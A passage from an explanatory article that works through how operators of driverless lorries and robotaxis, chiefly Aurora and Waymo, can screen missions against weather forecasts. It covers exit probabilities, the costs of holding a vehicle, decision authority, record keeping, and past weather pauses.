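Every forecast is below the limit, so a dispatcher who skipped the fourth step would send the lorry. But the lorry has about a 16 per cent chance of meeting a gust above its limit, nearly all of it on the plain. To keep the chance at any one point below 3 per cent, the forecast there has to be below the limit by about 1.9 times the typical error, which on the plain means a forecast of no more than 27.5 mph. If a better forecast cut the typical error to 2 mph, the dispatcher could accept 31 mph and the lorry could leave at noon.

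A delay might also solve the problem. Suppose the forecast gusts three hours later are 23 mph on the bridge, 22 mph on the plain and 20 mph at the destination. Forecasts further ahead have larger typical errors, here 4, 5 and 6 mph, but the total chance is still only about 1 per cent. The dispatcher has to repeat the whole screening for the delayed trip, because a later start that avoids wind on the plain could put the lorry in fog at its destination.

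The timing of the repeated checks depends on where the lorry can stop. If it passes the last safe parking place before the plain at 13:50, a new forecast at 14:00 comes too late. Checking shortly before each suitable parking place is therefore more useful than checking every hour.

### When holding is worth the cost

A simple rule for the fifth step is to hold the vehicle if

p × C > H,

where p is the chance that the vehicle will leave its ODD in the middle of the trip, C the cost of such an exit and H the cost of holding. Suppose an exit costs $20,000 on average, including recovery, late freight and occasional damage, and holding costs $600. The break-even chance is then H/C, or 3 per cent. Both sums are illustrative. For the lorry leaving at noon, the expected cost of an exit is about $3,300, more than five times the cost of holding it.

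The rule assumes that holding removes the risk, which is true of a cancelled trip but not of a delayed one. A delay is worth its cost only if

(p₁ − p₂) × C > H,

where p₁ is the chance of an exit if the vehicle leaves now and p₂ the chance if it leaves later. The three-hour delay reduces the chance from 16 to 1 per cent, which saves about $3,000 for $600. If the wind were due to last all day and the chance fell only to 14 per cent, the delay would save $400 and not be worth it. That wouldn't justify leaving at noon, since the dispatcher could still cancel or choose another route.

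Both costs vary. Waiting costs more when the cargo can spoil, and Aurora (2026) has begun supervised deliveries both for a berry company and for a company that hauls sand for oil and gas wells. The cost of an exit must also include injuries. If one exit in a thousand killed someone and the operator valued a life at $10 million, that alone would add $10,000 to C and lower the break-even chance to 2 per cent.

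A storm over a whole city also raises C, because many stranded vehicles need the same remote staff and recovery crews at once. If this doubled C to $40,000, the break-even chance would fall to 1.5 per cent. An operator that assessed each taxi as if it were the only one on the road would therefore send too many out.

### Why long missions are harder

The longer a vehicle drives, the more chances it has to meet bad weather. If exits occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of at least one in t hours is

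p = 1 − e^(−λt).

At a rate of 0.01 per hour, the chance is about 4 per cent over four hours and 14 per cent over fifteen. If the break-even chance is 3 per cent, the operator would hold every mission longer than about three hours.

In February 2026 Aurora announced that it had validated driverless operation on a route of about 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix, which takes its lorries over 15 hours at their usual 65 mph. Assuming a constant rate of exit from the operational design domain is a simplification, because a lorry may face almost no risk on a settled day and a great deal on a stormy afternoon. The forecast is also less accurate for the fifteenth hour than for the first, so the later hours require a wider margin.

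Aurora advertises that its system needs no rest breaks and can cut transit times nearly in half. Human drivers can also use rest breaks to check the forecast while safely parked, so an operator that removes the breaks should plan other places where it could hold the lorry. El Paso would be an obvious choice on this route because Aurora already uses a terminal there.

If such checks warned of four in five exits early enough for the lorry to wait somewhere safe, the rate of unplanned exits would fall to 0.002 per hour. The chance of one over fifteen hours would then be 3 per cent, which is the break-even point. About one trip in nine would include a planned wait for the weather, which would use up some of the time saved on rest breaks.

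### Who may hold a mission, and what to record

Aurora writes in its safety report that its Command Center dispatches the vehicles and that only authorised users can open the application needed to launch an autonomous trip. Under a separate policy, any employee who believes there is an unreasonable safety risk can report it as a possible reason to ground the test fleet.

A similar arrangement would suit weather decisions, because a needless hold does far less harm than a bad departure. Any dispatcher, remote worker or mechanic could be allowed to hold a mission, but only one named person could release it. That person should not be under pressure to deliver on time. Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) advertises 100 per cent on-time performance, and a dispatcher who wants to preserve such a record has a reason to approve a doubtful trip.

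American lorry inspectors have already designed a departure check for the vehicle itself, which Cullen (2022) describes in *CVSA Launches Enhanced Inspection Program for Autonomous Trucks*. Staff of the haulage company take a 40-hour course and then inspect a driverless lorry for 30 to 40 minutes before dispatch. If the lorry fails, it cannot leave until someone repairs it. Staff inspect it again at set intervals during the trip. On the road, the lorry has to report to the police that it passed the inspection, that its ADS is working and that it is inside its ODD. The Virginia Tech guidance by Krum and colleagues includes this inspection programme.

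An inspection cannot replace the weather check, because the forecast can change within an hour, while a defect such as worn brakes remains until someone repairs it. The lorry's report that it is inside its ODD also depends on its ODD monitor, so if the monitor misses the rain, the police will receive a false report.

Aurora's vehicles record sensor data, the operating state of the driving system and the vehicle's performance. After a crash, these records can help investigators reconstruct the drive. To judge whether the lorry should have left at all, they would also need:

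- the forecast that the dispatcher used, and when the forecaster issued it
- the version of the ODD in force, which can change within a day
- the margin and the estimated chance of an exit
- the decision, the reason for it and the name of the person who made it
- the results of later checks during the trip

The operator should keep the same record for missions that it held. A weather station still measures the gust on the plain when the lorry stays at the depot, so the operator can check afterwards whether the hold was necessary. Over a year, the weather should have exceeded the limit on about 3 in every 100 missions for which the estimated chance of this was 3 per cent. If it did so on 10 in every 100, the margins are too narrow.

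### How much weather cost Aurora

In 2025, bad weather "of all types constrained Aurora's driverless operations in Texas roughly 40% of the time", according to the company's February 2026 announcement. Aurora does not explain how it measured this. A constrained operation could be a late start, a cancelled run or a trip with a human at the wheel. Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026) reports that the weather "sidelined" the fleet for that share of the time, which is a stronger claim than Aurora's.

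The figure reflects Aurora's ODD as much as the Texas climate. When Aurora published its safety report, before its commercial launch, it planned to add driverless operation in bad weather later in 2025. Human drivers presumably kept hauling freight through much of the weather that held Aurora back. Aurora could still have delivered every load on time by scheduling driverless trips around storms and using lorries with human operators for other loads. Its revenue in the last quarter of 2025 came from both kinds of trip.

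Aurora's February 2026 software release extended driverless operation to rain, fog and heavy wind on motorways and surface streets. The company calls this a "step-change in potential uptime" but gives no rain rate, visibility or wind speed for the new limits, so an outsider cannot tell whether a 45 mph gust, for instance, would still keep a lorry at its terminal.

An observer rode in the lorries at this stage. An Aurora spokesperson quoted in Overdrive confirmed this for the Fort Worth to Phoenix route and said the automated system was responsible for all the driving. In its letter to shareholders, Aurora calls the observer "partner-requested" and promises a new fleet that could run without one. Although the observer was not there to drive, a person was still present if a lorry had to wait out a storm.

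In May 2026, Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) still described that fleet as about to launch. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reported the launch on 23 July, and Aurora (2026) confirmed it with its second-quarter results. Calling the trucks "driverless" does not by itself mean that the observers have gone, because Aurora had also used the word for trips with an observer aboard. How far the new software has reduced the 40 per cent is also unconfirmed.

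### Waymo's pauses on warnings and forecasts

Waymo has paused its taxis in response to both official warnings and forecasts. On Christmas Day 2025, it stopped service in the San Francisco Bay Area because of what it called the "critical severity" of an early-morning flash flood warning, according to KTVU. Guessing Headlights' *Another Week, Another Pause* reports that a spokesperson later confirmed service had resumed the same day.

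A flash flood watch stayed in effect until the following evening. The National Weather Service issues a watch when conditions favour flooding, and a warning when flooding is imminent or already happening. Waymo apparently treated the warning as a reason to stop but was willing to operate under the watch. This approach keeps pauses short, but it delays the decision to stop until the danger is close and many taxis may be on the road.

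Getting a fleet off the roads takes time. During the power cut a few days earlier, Waymo told its vehicles to pull over and park so that it could return them to its depots in waves, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). If the depots could take in 200 cars an hour, a fleet of 800 would need four hours to return. A warning one hour before the flood would leave 600 taxis on the streets when it arrived. A forecast several hours ahead would let them finish their trips and return.

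On Friday 22 May 2026, two days after the unforecast flooding in Atlanta, Waymo paused service in Texas "out of an abundance of caution for the forecasted severe weather", CBS News reported. CBS News counted four Texas cities, but EVWire reported that San Antonio service had been suspended since late April, so the forecast affected at most three. By 25 May, Waymo had paused service in six American cities, including Atlanta and Nashville. It did not say when service in Texas would resume.

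Waymo attributed its Bay Area pause on Monday 23 November 2026 to "severe atmospheric river forecasts, historic King Tides, and public safety advisories", according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). (An atmospheric river is a long band of moist air that can bring heavy rain, and king tides are the highest tides of the year.) The dates of king tides are known years ahead, so a fleet can foresee that part of the flood risk almost as easily as the edge of its map, but the storm that adds to it is uncertain.

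| Pause | Trigger | Timing | Return to service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area, 25 December 2025 | Flash flood warning | After the warning | The same day |
| Texas, 22 May 2026 | Forecast of severe weather | Before the forecast weather | No date given |
| Bay Area, 18 November 2026 | Storm and flooded streets | After taxis got stuck, though Waymo had already reduced the fleet | The next morning |
| Bay Area, 23 November 2026 | Forecast storm, high tides and official advice | About a day before the main rain | Gradually, as the weather improved |

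The forecast became milder before Waymo's pause began. World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務*, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reports that the latest forecast was for moderate rain on Tuesday and Wednesday, with gusts of 30 to 40 mph. Tidal flooding remained a concern. San Francisco recorded its highest November water levels in more than 40 years on Tuesday morning, according to The Straits Times' *'King tide' waves batter California coast, soaking San Francisco* (2026). Water partly submerged cars in nearby Pacifica, but the region avoided the mass disruption to holiday travel that officials had feared.

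Nobody can know how many taxis would have got stuck that week. The milder weather does not show that the pause was a mistake, because Waymo had to decide based on the chance of flooding. Withdrawing the taxis at four on Monday morning is harder to defend, because the mayor had advised residents to use that day for errands and travel. Forecasters did expect some tidal flooding from Monday, but a ban limited to low streets near the water might have covered that risk and kept most of the service running for another day.

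### Objections to screening

Forecasts miss local storms, as the flooding in Atlanta showed, but screening can be worthwhile even if they miss many of them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 missions would meet weather beyond the limit, and that the forecast identifies 35 of them, misses 15 and causes 80 needless holds. With the earlier costs, the three policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Missions held | Unplanned exits | Total cost |
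|---|---|---|---|
| Send every vehicle | 0 | 50 | $1,000,000 |
| Hold every vehicle | 1,000 | 0 | $600,000 |
| Screen by forecast | 115 | 15 | $369,000 |

Screening is the cheapest policy even though 70 per cent of the holds are needless and 30 per cent of the exits still happen. In the 15 missions where vehicles leave the ODD, they depend entirely on their monitors and fallback. An operator can reduce the number of exits by repeating the checks and avoiding places that often flood, but better forecasts alone can't bring it to zero.

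The people harmed by a needless hold may not be the ones who decide on it. A hold that loses Waymo $600 could also make a passenger miss a hospital appointment. Some passengers will drive themselves through the same storm, which moves part of the risk to another car. But a taxi stuck at a junction can block an ambulance, and the mayor had asked San Franciscans to avoid unnecessary travel during the November storms. Operators can reduce the harm by suspending service on a few streets before suspending it across a city, and by giving passengers enough notice to make other plans. They also need to base margins on measured forecast errors, since a margin chosen only out of caution tends to grow after every incident.

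The third objection is that screening can hinder development. A fleet that stays parked in the rain gains no experience of driving in it, and screening can hide a fault in the onboard software because the vehicle rarely encounters the conditions that would expose it. Waymo's interim flood remedy carried the same risk.

Developers can also collect this experience with a human operator in the vehicle, on a test track or in simulation. Losing 40 per cent of a fleet's working time also gives them a strong commercial reason to improve the software, but that incentive is much weaker in a city with two flood days a year. An operator there could pause for both days at little cost and leave the fault in place until a flood arrived without a forecast. Operators should therefore have to test how a vehicle responds to deep water, even if they intend to keep it away from floods.

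Expanding the ODD gradually partly answers both the second and third objections. Aurora began driverless trips between Dallas and Houston in April 2025 and added night driving in July. Trucking Dive reports that Aurora had to validate the system in fast-moving dust storms when it later extended its routes. The 2026 release added rain and heavy wind, slightly later than planned. In the 2025 safety report, ice was still outside the ODD, and Aurora's safeguard was to avoid deploying its lorries on icy roads. Waymo faces a similar task in Denver. According to the Los Angeles Times, it launched there in September 2026 but was still testing its vehicles in snow two months later.

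Each extension reduces the number of missions that the operator has to hold. If rain causes 60 per cent of the exits in the earlier example and the developer makes the lorry able to drive in it, the exit rate falls from 0.01 to 0.004 per hour. The chance of an exit over fifteen hours drops from 14 to 6 per cent, and the longest mission that stays below the break-even chance grows from about three hours to seven and a half.

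The same calculation would give the same result if the developer only raised the rain limit on paper, so the evidence for a higher limit matters more than the limit itself. Aurora says it ran more than four million tests before clearing its 2026 release, but that number does not show how heavy the rain was in those tests or how often the lorry failed.
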